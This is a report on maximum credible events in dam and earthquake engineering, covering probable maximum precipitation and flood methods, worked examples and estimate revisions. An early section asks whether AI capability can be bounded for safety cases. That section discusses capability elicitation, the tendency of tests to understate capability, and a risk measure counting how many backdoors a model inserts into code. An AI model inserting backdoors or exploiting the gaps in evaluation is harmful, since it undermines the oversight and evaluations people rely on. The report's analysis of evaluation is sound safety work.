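# Maximum credible events in dam and earthquake engineering, and whether AI capability can be bounded in the same way

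## What is a maximum credible event, and why would anyone want one for AI?

A maximum credible event is the largest storm, flood or earthquake that engineers think could reasonably happen at a given place. The idea is used mostly for dams. A large dam that fails can kill people all the way down the valley, so its designers cannot just build for the worst flood on record. The record covers a century at best, and the dam may have to stand for another. Designers need to estimate how much worse conditions could get, and for most of the last hundred years they worked out a maximum and built for it.

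AI developers have a problem that looks similar. Before releasing a model, a company has to decide how strong its safeguards should be. That depends on the most harm someone could do with the model, and the company has little besides its own tests to estimate this. If the company knew the maximum, it could design its safeguards for that level of harm and would not need stronger ones.

### Design events

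A structure's design event is the event it has to survive. For a dam, surviving a flood means only that the dam itself does not fail. *Extreme Floods and Earthquakes*, a chapter of a 1985 National Academies report on dam safety, explains that a spillway (the channel that lets excess water past a dam) exists mainly to protect the dam. An extraordinary flood that passes safely down the spillway may still do about as much damage downstream as it would have without the dam. Similarly, under the earthquake guidance in *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2005), from the US emergency agency FEMA, the design earthquake may seriously damage a dam but must not cause catastrophic failure, such as an uncontrolled release of the reservoir. The dam should also keep running, with little or no damage, after a smaller earthquake that could reasonably happen during its working life.

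One way to choose a design event is to estimate a maximum. For rain this is the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), which the US weather agency NOAA has defined as, in theory, the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, area, place and time of year. Hydrologists then calculate the flood that this rain would cause in a particular river basin. This is the probable maximum flood (PMF), a standard criterion for major dams. For earthquakes the maximum is the maximum credible earthquake (MCE), the largest that could occur on a recognised fault or within a source area. FEMA (2023) defines it as the largest earthquake that a source can "reasonably be expected" to generate, which is a weaker claim than saying that a larger one is physically impossible. FEMA also distinguishes the MCE, which is an estimate of what nature can produce, from the design event, which the owner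 may set at the MCE or lower depending on what would happen if the dam failed.

The other way is to name a level and state the small chance that an event exceeds it. Engineers express this as an annual exceedance probability (AEP), the chance of exceeding that level in any one year. The return period is the reciprocal of the AEP, so an AEP of 1 in 10,000 is a return period of 10,000 years. The name misleads people, since a 10,000-year flood could in principle happen twice in a decade. An owner wants to know the chance over the life of the structure. If every year carries an independent chance of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a century without the event is 0.9999^100, or about 99%, which leaves about a 1% chance of at least one.

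This is the usual earthquake test for large dams, according to a position paper of the International Commission on Large Dams printed in International Water Power & Dam Construction (2010). Ordinary buildings and bridges are typically designed for an earthquake with a return period of 475 years, or a 10% chance of occurring in 50 years. The same paper also says that a dam must withstand its maximum credible earthquake and discusses the 10,000-year event in the next sentence, so in practice engineers do not separate the two approaches sharply.

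A maximum has no probability attached, so an owner facing a bill for a bigger spillway cannot say how much safety the money buys. The maximum can also change. According to the 1985 National Academies chapter, a single storm larger than the estimated probable maximum precipitation (PMP) raises the estimate, which can make a previously adequate spillway inadequate.

A stated probability at least lets the owner compare costs with risks. But somebody has to choose it, and hydrology can't settle whether to build for the thousand-year flood or the million-year one. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, whose failure would probably kill people. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), if all of them had an AEP of 1 in 10,000, roughly two a year on average would face catastrophic failure. At 1 in 10 million, the same calculation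 gives about one every 600 years. Rough assessments put the PMP values now in use, which are supposed to be maximums, anywhere between those two probabilities, a thousandfold range. The 2024 report found no compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit, and it proposed redefining PMP as a depth with an extremely low annual chance of being exceeded.

People seem to have preferred a maximum mostly because it settles arguments about how much to spend. An engineer could always build a spillway for five times the PMF, as the 1985 chapter remarks, but most people would think that a waste. A maximum gives everyone a reason to stop adding capacity. It also reassures the public, perhaps too much. The same chapter criticizes a "myth of absolute safety", fed by official descriptions of the PMF as a flood with virtually no chance of being exceeded.

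Dams very rarely fail because a flood exceeded their design criteria, as the 2024 National Academies committee acknowledged even while it strongly criticized the theory. This is weaker evidence for the estimates than it seems, because few natural events have come close enough to test them, and many dams whose spillways are too small by the probable maximum flood standard are also still standing.

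### The most a model can do

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. The conditions matter a great deal for AI because a model may fail a task when given a plain question, then manage it with software tools, a few hours of computation and a prompt refined over a week. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computation and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that careful elicitation is important because testers who do it badly will underestimate the model.

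A capability bound is a stated level of performance that someone argues an AI system will not exceed under stated conditions. Few people use the term, but the idea appears in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, which defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces a numerical upper bound on the score particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular setting. The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) a model inserts into a company's code per month. The evaluators choose the measure, build a stand-in task that resembles the dangerous one, get the best performance they can from the model on it, and extrapolate. Researchers disagree about whether this can work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower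 bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

Safeguards need to be based on an upper bound on what a model can do, even though a best estimate would be much easier to get. If a company sized its safeguards to its median estimate, they would have the same defect as a dam built for a typical flood. Half the time the model would be more capable than the estimate, and those are the cases the safeguards are for.

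Another reason, with no real counterpart in dams, is that a popular model has an enormous number of users. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, warned in its guidelines that users may try many different approaches, and that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. If one user in 100,000 would find a prompt that brings out a dangerous skill, a team of twenty testers will almost certainly miss it. Among ten million users, about a hundred will find it, and only one of them needs to post it online. The safeguard therefore has to hold against the best attempt anyone makes, and the company can learn very little about that from the average attempt.

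European policy already reflects some of this. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their models with elicitation at least as good as that of the people who might misuse them. They also agree to add a safety margin to allow for tests that understate a model's capabilities and for capability gains after testing. The margin should be appropriate to the risk, but the Code does not specify its size. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) similarly recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins. This is sensible, but companies still have to guess how large the margin should be, and establishing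 a maximum would be one way to avoid that.

A company that had a capability bound would put it in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way and setting. It needs an objective that defines how safe is safe enough, arguments that the system meets that objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case does not hold. The reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport developed safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. Critics say safety cases give false assurance, and there is little hard evidence either way about how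 well they work. Safety cases for AI are still at an early stage. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds that the field has no coherent structure that developers can reuse from one model to the next.

The simplest safety case for an AI system is an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. A capability bound would support that claim. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example, but say they do not claim it would be sufficient. Under its objective, which a dam engineer could have written, the risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches 1 in 10 million a year. Its allowance for the unknown is less strict. The developer adds a buffer for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, plus a buffer for some additional training,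 and writes a new safety case once the model has used these up. The first buffer relies on a forecast of improvement, whereas a dam engineer who had allowed for the expected growth in floods would still need a maximum.

The lack of a maximum credible event for AI has already affected developers' decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. They added these safeguards even though they had not shown that the models could provide such help.

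### Record, extension, limit

The maxima in dam and earthquake engineering differ a lot in their details, but they all have the same three parts: a record of past events, a procedure that extends the record to events nobody has seen, and a limiting argument. The limiting argument is a reason, independent of the record, why the quantity cannot exceed a stated value.

| | Record | Extension | Limiting argument |
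|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Catalogues of extreme storms | Move a storm to the site and scale up its moisture | Nature limits how much rain can fall (disputed) |
| Earthquakes | Past earthquakes and traces of old fault movement | Estimate how often each magnitude recurs, or read magnitude from the size of the fault | A fault is only so large |
| AI capability | Test results from existing models | Trend lines and safety margins | Unknown |

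It matters that the reason for a limit is independent of the record of past events. If the only reason is that nothing larger has happened yet, a larger event would disprove the limit, and the engineer would have to go back to extrapolating from the record. The length of a fault gives an independent reason. On the simplest view, an earthquake cannot break more fault than there is, and this would be true even if nobody had ever recorded an earthquake there. Without such a reason, extrapolation will usually give larger events the further it is carried, and someone has to choose where to stop.

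For AI, the first two columns can be filled fairly well. Developers and outside testers have plenty of results and have ways, good or bad, of extrapolating from them. A candidate for the third column might come from physics or mathematics, or from the computation and data a developer can get. If nothing fills it, safeguard designers would have to do what the 2024 committee proposed for rain and choose a level with a small chance of being exceeded, provided they can find a way to estimate that chance.

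Whether AI capability can be bounded may depend on what the bound covers. A bound on one finished model, running on known hardware with known tools, is a much more modest claim than a bound on whatever developers will have built by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats everything from a plateau near current levels to a dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030, and it mentions technical limits only as unforeseen obstacles that could slow progress.

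Applying the maximum credible event to AI is not an established method. Dam engineers do not write about AI, and the people who evaluate AI models borrow the safety case from other industries but do not seem to have published any detailed work on the maximum credible event. The comparison is therefore this report's own argument, and the sources on each side are evidence only about their own field. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that AI developers are spending vast sums to increase the capability that a bound would have to limit, whereas nobody is deliberately working to make storms larger.

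## How is probable maximum precipitation calculated?

Meteorologists calculate a probable maximum precipitation (PMP) by taking the worst storms on record, moving them on paper to the basin under study, and working out how much rain each would have dropped if the air had been as moist as it ever gets there. The largest result, after some smoothing, is the PMP. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the inputs, since the arithmetic is only a few multiplications.

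The method goes back to a flood in March 1913 that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. The Miami Conservancy District, which was responsible for protecting Ohio's Miami River valley, had to estimate the most rain that could fall on the river's basin. Its engineers collected records of extreme storms from around the United States and wrote rules for placing those storms over the valley. In the early 1940s the US Weather Bureau added a correction for moisture. The basic equation has not changed since, as the 2024 National Academies committee noted with some disapproval.

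### The storm catalogue

The calculation starts with a catalogue of extreme storms. Each entry gives the greatest average depth of rain over a range of areas, usually from 10 to 20,000 square miles, and a range of durations, usually from 6 to 72 hours. Averages matter because a reservoir collects water from its whole basin, so a cloudburst over one hillside may not endanger the dam. By 1985 the US Army Corps of Engineers had published data on about 550 storms, according to *Probable Maximum Precipitation (PMP) Estimates*, an appendix to the National Academies' report on dam safety from that year.

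Some of the most important entries come from ordinary containers that happened to be outside. Official rain gauges are usually too far apart to measure the centre of a violent thunderstorm, so after a big storm surveyors looked for open-topped containers that had collected rain. Dividing the volume of water in a container by the area of its opening gives the depth of rain. At D'Hanis, Texas, in May 1935, a cattle trough collected 560 mm in 2.75 hours. Near Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942, a mason jar collected 780 mm in 4.5 hours, which is more than London gets in a typical year. The 2024 National Academies report lists both as world records for their durations.

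The jar is better evidence than it sounds, because surveyors collected more than 400 measurements around Smethport, which had no standard gauges, and the floods and debris flows there were as extreme as the rain. A more serious problem is that storms were often surveyed because of the damage they did. Surveyors examined D'Hanis closely because people had died, and Smethport because the storm had wrecked railways. A similar storm over empty country might have gone unrecorded. The US Geological Survey has measured many extreme floods for which little or no rainfall information exists, and the National Academies committee inferred that the catalogue is missing many storms of PMP size. Funding for surveys also dried up after the last major federal dam was finished in the early 1980s, although weather radar has since filled some of the gap.

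Nobody knows how many years or how much land the catalogue really covers, so it is not a statistical sample, and a meteorologist cannot use it to calculate an error range in the normal way.

### Moving a storm

Storm transposition means treating a storm observed in one place as if it could have occurred in another. The 1985 National Academies appendix introduces it with the question of why a disastrous storm could not have happened somewhere else.

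Using records from a whole region makes them much more likely to include a very rare storm. Suppose a certain depth of rain falls on any given basin about once in 100,000 years, and a region contains 1,000 similar basins far enough apart that no storm hits two of them. That much rain should then fall on one of the basins about once a century, so a century of records has a fair chance of including it.

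The meteorologist has to decide how far each storm can travel, and mountains are usually the boundary. The Miami engineers left out a huge storm that fell on the eastern edge of the Blue Ridge in North Carolina in July 1916 because they thought such storms could not cross the mountains. Weather Bureau meteorologists and their successors used the same reasoning for Smethport, drawing a region about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York, with its eastern edge near the western crest of the Appalachians. The 2024 National Academies committee found this plausible but said nobody had presented compelling scientific arguments for it.

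Meteorologists are also more willing to move a storm to places where the same type of storm has occurred before. But extreme storms are often hard to classify. In 2021, the remnants of Hurricane Ida dropped PMP-size rain on the northeastern United States in under four hours. A meteorologist could reasonably classify that storm as tropical, extratropical or local, and the choice would change the PMP in the places where it might be moved.

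### Adding moisture

A storm in the catalogue probably did not have the wettest air it could have had. To work out how much that matters, it helps to have a model of where rain comes from. The 2024 National Academies committee uses a simple one that Charles Doswell and colleagues set out in 1996:

P = E × q × w × D

Here P is the depth of rain at a point, D is how long the rain lasts, and w is the average speed of the updraft, the rising air that feeds the storm. q is the amount of water vapour in the air entering the updraft, and E is the precipitation efficiency, roughly the share of that vapour that reaches the ground as rain. A factor for air density makes the units consistent. For example, the rain at Smethport averaged 173 mm an hour. If the air there carried 20 grams of vapour per kilogram and all of it fell as rain, the air must have risen at an average of a little over 2 metres a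 second for four and a half hours.

Calculating the largest possible P for a fixed duration requires the largest possible values of E, q and w. Meteorologists in the 1940s could estimate the largest q because weather stations had measured humidity for decades. They could not measure w, which is still very hard to measure in the most violent storms. They could not determine E either, although it is close to 1 in the heaviest rain.

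They got round this by using the rain itself as the measurement. Dividing both sides of the equation by q gives

E × w × D = observed rain / storm moisture

so a storm's rain and moisture are enough to calculate the product on the left, even though nobody could measure E or w. If some storm in the catalogue had the largest value of that product that is possible, then the most rain possible is that value times the most moisture possible:

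PMP = observed rain × maximum moisture / storm moisture

This step is moisture maximization. A storm that had 80% of the maximum moisture gets multiplied by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

The derivation requires moisture and storm dynamics to be independent, so that the same storm in wetter air would have had the same updraft and efficiency. This assumption is doubtful because condensing vapour releases heat, which drives the updraft. The National Academies committee concluded that research contradicts it.

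The derivation also requires at least one storm in the catalogue to have come close to the greatest possible efficiency, where "efficiency" covers everything that affects rainfall except moisture. A Weather Bureau account from 1967 assumes that at least one recorded storm had winds "very near the maximum that nature can be expected to produce". If the most efficient storm on record reached only 80% of the greatest possible efficiency, the PMP would be 20% too low, and nothing in the calculation would show the error. The 1985 National Academies appendix acknowledged that having too few storms would make the estimate low, and that adjusting only for moisture probably does too. It added that these errors might be offset because the most efficient storms may not be able to occur in the wettest air.

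For most historical storms, nobody measured the vapour inside the storm, so meteorologists estimate it from the dew point at the ground, which is the temperature to which air must cool before its vapour starts to condense. They assume that the air above is saturated and cools at a standard rate with height, and calculate the precipitable water, which is the depth of water that would result if all the vapour in the column condensed. To find the right dew point, they trace the air upwind, guess which of it fed the storm, and look for weather stations that it passed over. If a storm near the coast has no stations upwind, they use the sea surface temperature instead. Different analysts get different answers because these steps require judgement.

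In current practice, the "maximum" moisture may be based on the dew point with a return period of 100 years, or on a sea temperature two standard deviations above average. The National Academies committee pointed out that neither is an upper bound, and saw no obvious reason to use different parts of the distribution for the two. Meteorologists also assume the storm could have happened up to two weeks closer to the warm season, so they would compare a storm on 16 April with the maximum for 30 April.

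Practitioners customarily cap the moisture factor at 1.5 to avoid over-adjusting the storm. The committee found no clear justification for this number. The cap affects storms that had unusually dry air for their place and season. For a given amount of rain, those are the most efficient storms in the catalogue, and the method depends on them.

### Terrain and smoothing

When air climbs a mountain, it cools and drops more of its water on the windward side. A ridge further upwind can block moisture near the ground, so meteorologists count only the vapour above the ridge's average height.

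Allowing for the slope is harder. The US National Weather Service developed a procedure for separating the rain due to the storm itself from the rain due to the mountain, so that meteorologists could move only the storm's share to the new site and then add the effect of the mountain there. Recent studies have avoided this procedure because it is so complicated, and instead use a ratio from ordinary rainfall statistics. If the 100-year rainfall is 240 mm at the new site and 200 mm at the old one, they multiply the storm's rainfall by 1.2.

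This is convenient, but the ratio includes every other difference between the two places, such as how many gauges they have. It can also point in the wrong direction. According to the National Academies committee, the Upper Ohio Valley has lower 100-year rainfall than the surrounding area for durations under a day, but higher PMP estimates.

The last step is envelopment, which means drawing smooth curves over the largest values. The largest depths at different durations come from different storms, and the catalogue has no great storm for some durations. Suppose the largest adjusted depths for a basin were 500 mm in 6 hours, 520 mm in 12 hours and 800 mm in 24 hours. The 12-hour value is probably low by chance, and a smooth curve through the other two would raise it to around 650 mm. Meteorologists also draw these curves across storm areas of different sizes, and then smooth the map so that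 neighbouring basins get similar values.

Smoothing is a sensible response to a short storm catalogue, but it has little basis in storm physics or statistics. Several recent state studies have left it out, so their estimates tend to be lower, and the PMP can change abruptly between adjacent places.

### Two worked examples

The Smethport depth shows how the factors combine. Only the 780 mm in this table was measured, and the other values are illustrative. The example assumes that the air in the storm held 60 mm of precipitable water, and that the maximum for the season is 75 mm at Smethport and 67.5 mm at the basin of interest.

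| Step | Factor | Rain in 4.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Observed at Smethport | | 780 mm |
| Raise moisture to the local maximum | 75 / 60 = 1.25 | 975 mm |
| Move to a basin with less moisture | 67.5 / 75 = 0.90 | 878 mm |
| Adjust for slightly steeper terrain | 1.05 | 921 mm |

The local maximum of 75 mm cancels out, so a meteorologist could simply multiply by 67.5/60, or 1.125. The resulting depth is for a single point. A real study would repeat the calculation with average depths over areas the size of the basin, do the same for every other storm that could have occurred there, and draw an envelope around the results.

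The decision whether to move the storm at all matters more than any of these factors. If the meteorologist decides that Smethport could not have happened at this basin, the 921 mm is excluded and a smaller storm sets the PMP. Several recent state studies in the eastern United States came out 20 to 60% below the older federal values, largely because they restricted where Smethport and a few other storms could be moved.

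*24-hour Probable Maximum Precipitation Updating Study* (Lin, 2015) estimated the PMP for Hong Kong, whose government needed it to assess landslide risk. The main storm used was Typhoon Morakot, which dropped about 1,600 mm of rain in 24 hours on the mountains of Taiwan in August 2009. Lin first removed the effect of Taiwan's mountains, which left 864 mm at the storm's centre. He then calculated a terrain factor of 1.42 for Tai Mo Shan, Hong Kong's highest peak, by comparing its average yearly maximum rainfall with that of three stations unaffected by the mountains. Multiplying 864 mm by this factor gives 1,227 mm.

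The moisture factor was 1.304, the ratio of the maximum precipitable water in Hong Kong (96.48 mm) to that in the storm (74.0 mm). The final PMP is therefore 1,600 mm in 24 hours, which is about what Morakot dropped on Taiwan. The highest 24-hour rainfall among the Hong Kong storms that Lin surveyed was 956 mm.

The moisture factor depends on very few readings. Lin took the storm's dew point as 24°C, the average of 23.3°C at one station and 24.6°C at another. In this range, each degree changes the precipitable water by about 9%. The PMP would have been roughly 1,700 mm using only the cooler station and roughly 1,500 mm using only the warmer one.

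### Hershfield's statistical method

Many places do not have good records of individual storms, but do have a rain gauge that someone has read every day for decades. In 1961 David Hershfield, a hydrologist at the US Weather Bureau, published a method that needs only the largest rainfall in each year, such as the wettest 24 hours:

PMP = mean + K × standard deviation

Hershfield's formula estimates the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) at a gauge as the mean of the yearly maxima plus K times their standard deviation. He calculated K for more than 2,600 stations, found that the highest value was close to 15, and proposed using 15. At a gauge where the yearly maxima average 100 mm with a standard deviation of 35 mm, the PMP would be 100 + 15 × 35, or 625 mm.

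To find K for a station, Hershfield set aside the largest value on record, took the mean and standard deviation of the rest, and counted how many standard deviations above that mean the largest value was. If the largest value were included, a freak storm in a short record would inflate the standard deviation and so appear less unusual. In a record of 50 years, no value can be more than about 6.9 standard deviations above the mean when the mean and standard deviation include it, so a K of 15 would be impossible.

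Lin describes this statistical method as another form of storm transposition, in which the meteorologist moves K from place to place instead of a storm. The meteorologist applies the highest K found at any gauge in the collection to all the others. Hershfield had no physical reason for stopping at 15, and a sufficiently unusual storm at any station would raise it. He later found that 15 was too high for rainy places and too low for dry ones, and let K vary with the average rainfall and the duration. The method is still useful for quick estimates, and Lin used it in Hong Kong to check the result from Morakot.

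### From rain to flood

Dam engineers need to know the flow of water, so hydrologists convert the PMP into a probable maximum flood (PMF). The PMP gives total rainfall depths for different durations, which hydrologists have to arrange as a storm over the basin. On flat land they can use a standard elliptical pattern. They generally assume that the storm doesn't move, which can make the estimated flood too large or too small depending on which way the river runs.

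The order in which the rain falls also matters. The 1985 National Academies appendix recommends dividing a 72-hour storm into 6-hour blocks and putting the heaviest block next to the second heaviest. If lighter rain fell between them, the heaviest 12 hours of the storm would produce less rain than the 12-hour PMP.

Hydrologists then subtract the water that soaks into the ground and calculate how quickly the rest reaches the reservoir. An average of 500 mm of rain over a basin of 200 square kilometres is 100 million cubic metres of water. If a tenth soaks in and the rest arrives evenly over 24 hours, the flow is about 1,040 cubic metres a second. Real floods arrive in a surge, so the peak would be higher, by an amount that depends on the steepness and shape of the basin.

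In cold regions the rain may also fall on snow. The appendix advises against combining the deepest possible snow, the fastest possible melting and the greatest possible spring rain, because together they would give "an improbable flood". For a small basin where rain is the main cause of flooding, it suggests combining the PMP with a snowpack expected once in 100 years. The estimated maximum flood therefore depends partly on a judgment about how severe a combination of conditions to assume.

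### Physics, statistics and judgement

The official definition of PMP refers to what is "physically possible", but physics supplies only part of the calculation.

| Step | Physics | Statistics | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm catalogue | Measured rain | Not a proper sample | Which storms to survey |
| Transposition | Mountains block moisture | Little | How far a storm can move |
| Moisture maximization | Warmer saturated air holds more water | 100-year dew point | Which air fed the storm, and the cap of 1.5 |
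| Terrain | Rising air cools and drops rain | Ratio of 100-year rainfalls | Whether to trust that ratio |
| Envelopment | Little | Little | Where to draw the curve |
| Hershfield's method | None | Mean and standard deviation | How to choose K |
| PMP to PMF | Water balance and flow | 100-year snowpack | Order of the rain, and how much snow to add |

The moisture step has the strongest physical basis, because physics determines how much water a saturated column of air contains at a given dew point. But the highest dew point comes from weather records, and the strongest updraft comes from the storm catalogue. Most of the apparent physical limit in PMP therefore depends on past observations, and a storm more efficient than any in the catalogue would raise it.

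The World Meteorological Organization acknowledged in its 1986 manual, as quoted in the 2024 National Academies report, that there is no objective way to assess the accuracy of a PMP estimate and that the judgement of meteorologists is most important. It also gave a second, "operational" definition, under which PMP consists of the steps that meteorologists follow to reach their answer. The National Academies committee objected that this definition makes it impossible to estimate the uncertainty. If PMP means whatever the procedure produces, there is no separate true value to compare the estimate with.

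## Does rainfall have an upper limit, and have the estimates held?

There must be some limit to how much rain can fall in a day, but nobody has worked out what it is. Published estimates of the limit have held up fairly well. A few storms have exceeded them, mostly by a little, but meteorologists have sometimes cut an estimate by more than half or nearly doubled it when revising it.

### From "maximum possible" to "probable maximum"

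In 1939 the US Weather Bureau said its studies aimed to find the storm "which cannot under any combination of meteorological factors be exceeded", according to the history of the method in the 2024 National Academies report. Its meteorologists called this limit the maximum possible precipitation. In 1947 they still defined it as a depth that rain could reach but not exceed, although they added that any figure was an estimate because nobody fully knew the laws that limit rainfall.

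Robert Horton, the leading American hydrologist of his time, made the best-known argument for a limit. He wrote that a small stream cannot produce a major Mississippi flood for much the same reason that a hen cannot lay an egg a yard across. The Weather Bureau quoted him in 1960 and applied his reasoning to rain.

This is a good reason to think that a limit exists, but it doesn't help much in finding it. It is easy to rule out a hen's egg a yard wide. A dam designer's problem is more like deciding whether a hen could lay an egg 10 centimetres long, which requires either measuring a great many eggs or knowing a lot about hens. A 1964 hydrology handbook has the same gap. It argued that if rainfall has an upper bound, it must have a lowest upper bound, and that this is the PMP. The first step is mathematically sound, but the argument doesn't show that the number meteorologists calculate from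 old storms is anywhere near the lowest upper bound.

Horton tried to find the limit by studying the physical processes that produce rainfall. From 1919 he studied how fast and wide an updraft could be and how much vapour it could carry, and later he studied downdrafts, raindrop sizes and the rotation of storms. He was still working on the problem when he died in 1945, and never produced a complete theory. Few people have continued the work, and meteorologists still cannot say how fast the strongest possible updraft would be. The National Academies committee concluded that no theory from first principles supports an upper bound on rainfall or shows how large it would be.

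In 1956 the Weather Bureau changed the name from "maximum possible" to "probable maximum" precipitation and described the two terms as synonymous. It explained in 1960 that the old name sounded too certain given the limits of the data, and that it had changed the name with "no intention or implication of making the values any different". The word "probable" did not refer to a calculated probability. The new name weakened the Bureau's claim about the values, but engineers kept using them in the same way.

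The confidence gradually returned. The World Meteorological Organization's 1973 manual described PMP estimates as meeting the requirements of a design criterion. The 1986 edition added "with virtually no risk of being exceeded", a year after the National Academies' report on dam safety had warned about a "myth of absolute safety".

### How the estimates compare with real storms

In NOAA's *Comparison of Generalized Estimates of Probable Maximum Precipitation With Greatest Observed Rainfalls* (1980), John Riedel and Louis Schreiner of the National Weather Service compared 675 storms in the United States east of the 105th meridian, near Denver, with the PMP for the place where each storm fell. The comparison covered areas of 10 to 20,000 square miles and durations of 6 to 72 hours. About a quarter of the storms reached at least half of PMP for some combination of area and duration, and about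 1% came within 20% of it.

Two individual readings were higher than PMP, one from the jar at Smethport and the other from Cherry Creek, Colorado, where about 610 mm fell in less than six hours in May 1935. But the PMP they were compared with is an average over 10 square miles, and both storms averaged less than that over the same area.

This comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because it was close to circular. Meteorologists had calculated the eastern PMP values in 1978 by scaling up the largest storms from much the same catalogue, so an older storm could hardly have exceeded them. Riedel and Schreiner noted that a few very extreme storms set the level of PMP, which left most other storms far below it. A fair test needs storms that happened after the estimates were published, but only two of the 177 storms that reached half of PMP dated from 1978 or later.

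In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey tested a new study of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) for Texas, which a consulting firm, Applied Weather Associates, had finished the year before. Two of the firm's meteorologists, Kappel and Hultstrand (2018), found in *Hurricane Harvey* that the storm dropped more than 1,500 mm of rain at its centre in five days, and more than 500 mm over an area of more than 20,000 square miles. Its rainfall over 20,000 square miles exceeded the new PMP by 0.6% for 96 hours and by 4.4% for 120 hours. It stayed below the PMP for smaller areas and shorter durations.

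These percentages include a small upward adjustment for moisture, which the article gives as 2% in one place and 4% in another. Without it, the rain that fell exceeded PMP only at the 120-hour duration, and by about 2% at most. The older federal estimates did worse in some respects. They stop at 72 hours, so they gave no figure for the durations at which Harvey was most extreme. The National Academies committee also cites a study finding that Harvey exceeded earlier PMP estimates for three-day rainfall.

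The same committee also cites modelling in which Harvey follows the slower track that earlier forecasts had predicted and produces much higher maximum rainfall than it did.

No high-hazard dam failed. Texas officials contacted the owners of 340 dams in the affected area and learned of four failures, all at dams that the legislature had exempted from state rules. Kappel and Hultstrand credit good design and practice "as well as luck". They also say that Harvey confirmed their firm's study, which is a generous reading because the storm slightly exceeded the study's estimates within a year. Their account of PMP is also unclear, since they call it a theoretical upper limit and then say that PMP events "can and do occur".

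Hurricane Helene hit the southern Appalachians in September 2024. *Analysis of Historic Rainfall from Hurricane Helene* (Kappel and Venticinque, 2025) reports that the storm's rainfall exceeded that of some of the largest storms ever observed in the region, but not the estimates in PMP studies completed without Helene's data. This is better evidence than the 1980 comparison, although Kappel's firm had also produced those PMP studies, so it was again judging its own work.

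| Storm | Rain | Duration | Area | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Creek, 1935 | 523 mm | 6 hours | 10 square miles | 89% of PMP |
| Smethport, 1942 | 627 mm | 6 hours | 10 square miles | 97% of PMP |
| La Réunion, 2007 | 4,936 mm | 96 hours | One location | 32% above a curve drawn over world records |
| Harvey, 2017 | Over 500 mm | 120 hours | 20,000 square miles | 4.4% above PMP after adjustment |
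| Helene, 2024 | Over 760 mm | 48 hours | 10 square miles | Below PMP |

The clearest failure was of a different kind of estimate. Hydrologists have long plotted the world's record rainfalls against their duration and drawn a curve just above them. A 1994 National Academies review included one such curve as an apparent upper bound:

greatest rain in inches = 16.4 × (duration in hours)^0.48

For 96 hours the curve gives about 147 inches, or 3,725 mm. In February 2007 a tropical cyclone dropped 4,936 mm in 96 hours on La Réunion, a mountainous island in the Indian Ocean. The curve described the largest storms known when it was drawn and had no physical argument behind it, so a larger storm could exceed it.

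### Revisions, and who pays for them

If PMP were a physical limit, it should stay roughly the same while the estimates of it settle down. In 1989 a manual from the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds federal dams in the western states, predicted only minimal changes because knowledge of severe storms had "reached a plateau". The revisions collected in the National Academies history do not look much like a plateau:

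| Region | Revision | Change in PMP |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern US | 1947 to 1978 | Up 10 to 30% |
| Pacific Northwest, 47 river basins | 1966 to 1994 | From down 63% to up 98% |
| California, 38 river basins | 1961 to 1999 | From down 32% to up 53% |
| Colorado and New Mexico | 1988 to 2018 | From down 62% to up 27% |

The average changes were much smaller than the largest ones. In California, the average was between 0 and 10%, depending on the duration of the rain. But a dam owner needs the estimate for one particular basin. The 62% cut applies to 24-hour rain in North Park, a high valley in northern Colorado, where the old value was about 2.6 times the new one. If the new value is right, anyone who built a spillway for the old one wasted a lot of money, but if the old value was right, spillways designed for the new one will be far too small.

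Dam owners have a reason to prefer a lower PMP estimate. If the estimate rises, a dam that met the standard may need a bigger spillway, whereas a lower estimate may let a dam that failed the standard pass without any construction. The person who makes the decision is also very unlikely to face the consequences of a mistake. Suppose the true annual exceedance probability (AEP) of a dam's design rain is 1 in 10,000 when everyone thinks it is 1 in 100,000. The chance that rain exceeds the design amount during a manager's 30-year career is still only about 0.3%.

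This preference can affect the results more now because of how studies are done. The National Weather Service stopped working on PMP after its 1999 report on California, and since then states and dam owners have commissioned studies from consultants. Much of the calculation depends on judgement, so two competent meteorologists could in good faith reach quite different answers. Some recent choices, such as leaving out the final smoothing, have lowered the estimates.

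Nobody seems to have tested whether owners' interests affect the results, and lower values could have an innocent explanation. The old federal maps were drawn to cover every storm over huge regions, so they may have been too high in many places. The client is also not always an owner, since the Texas study was for the state regulator. After Harvey, the firm raised its tropical-storm estimates in part of the region.

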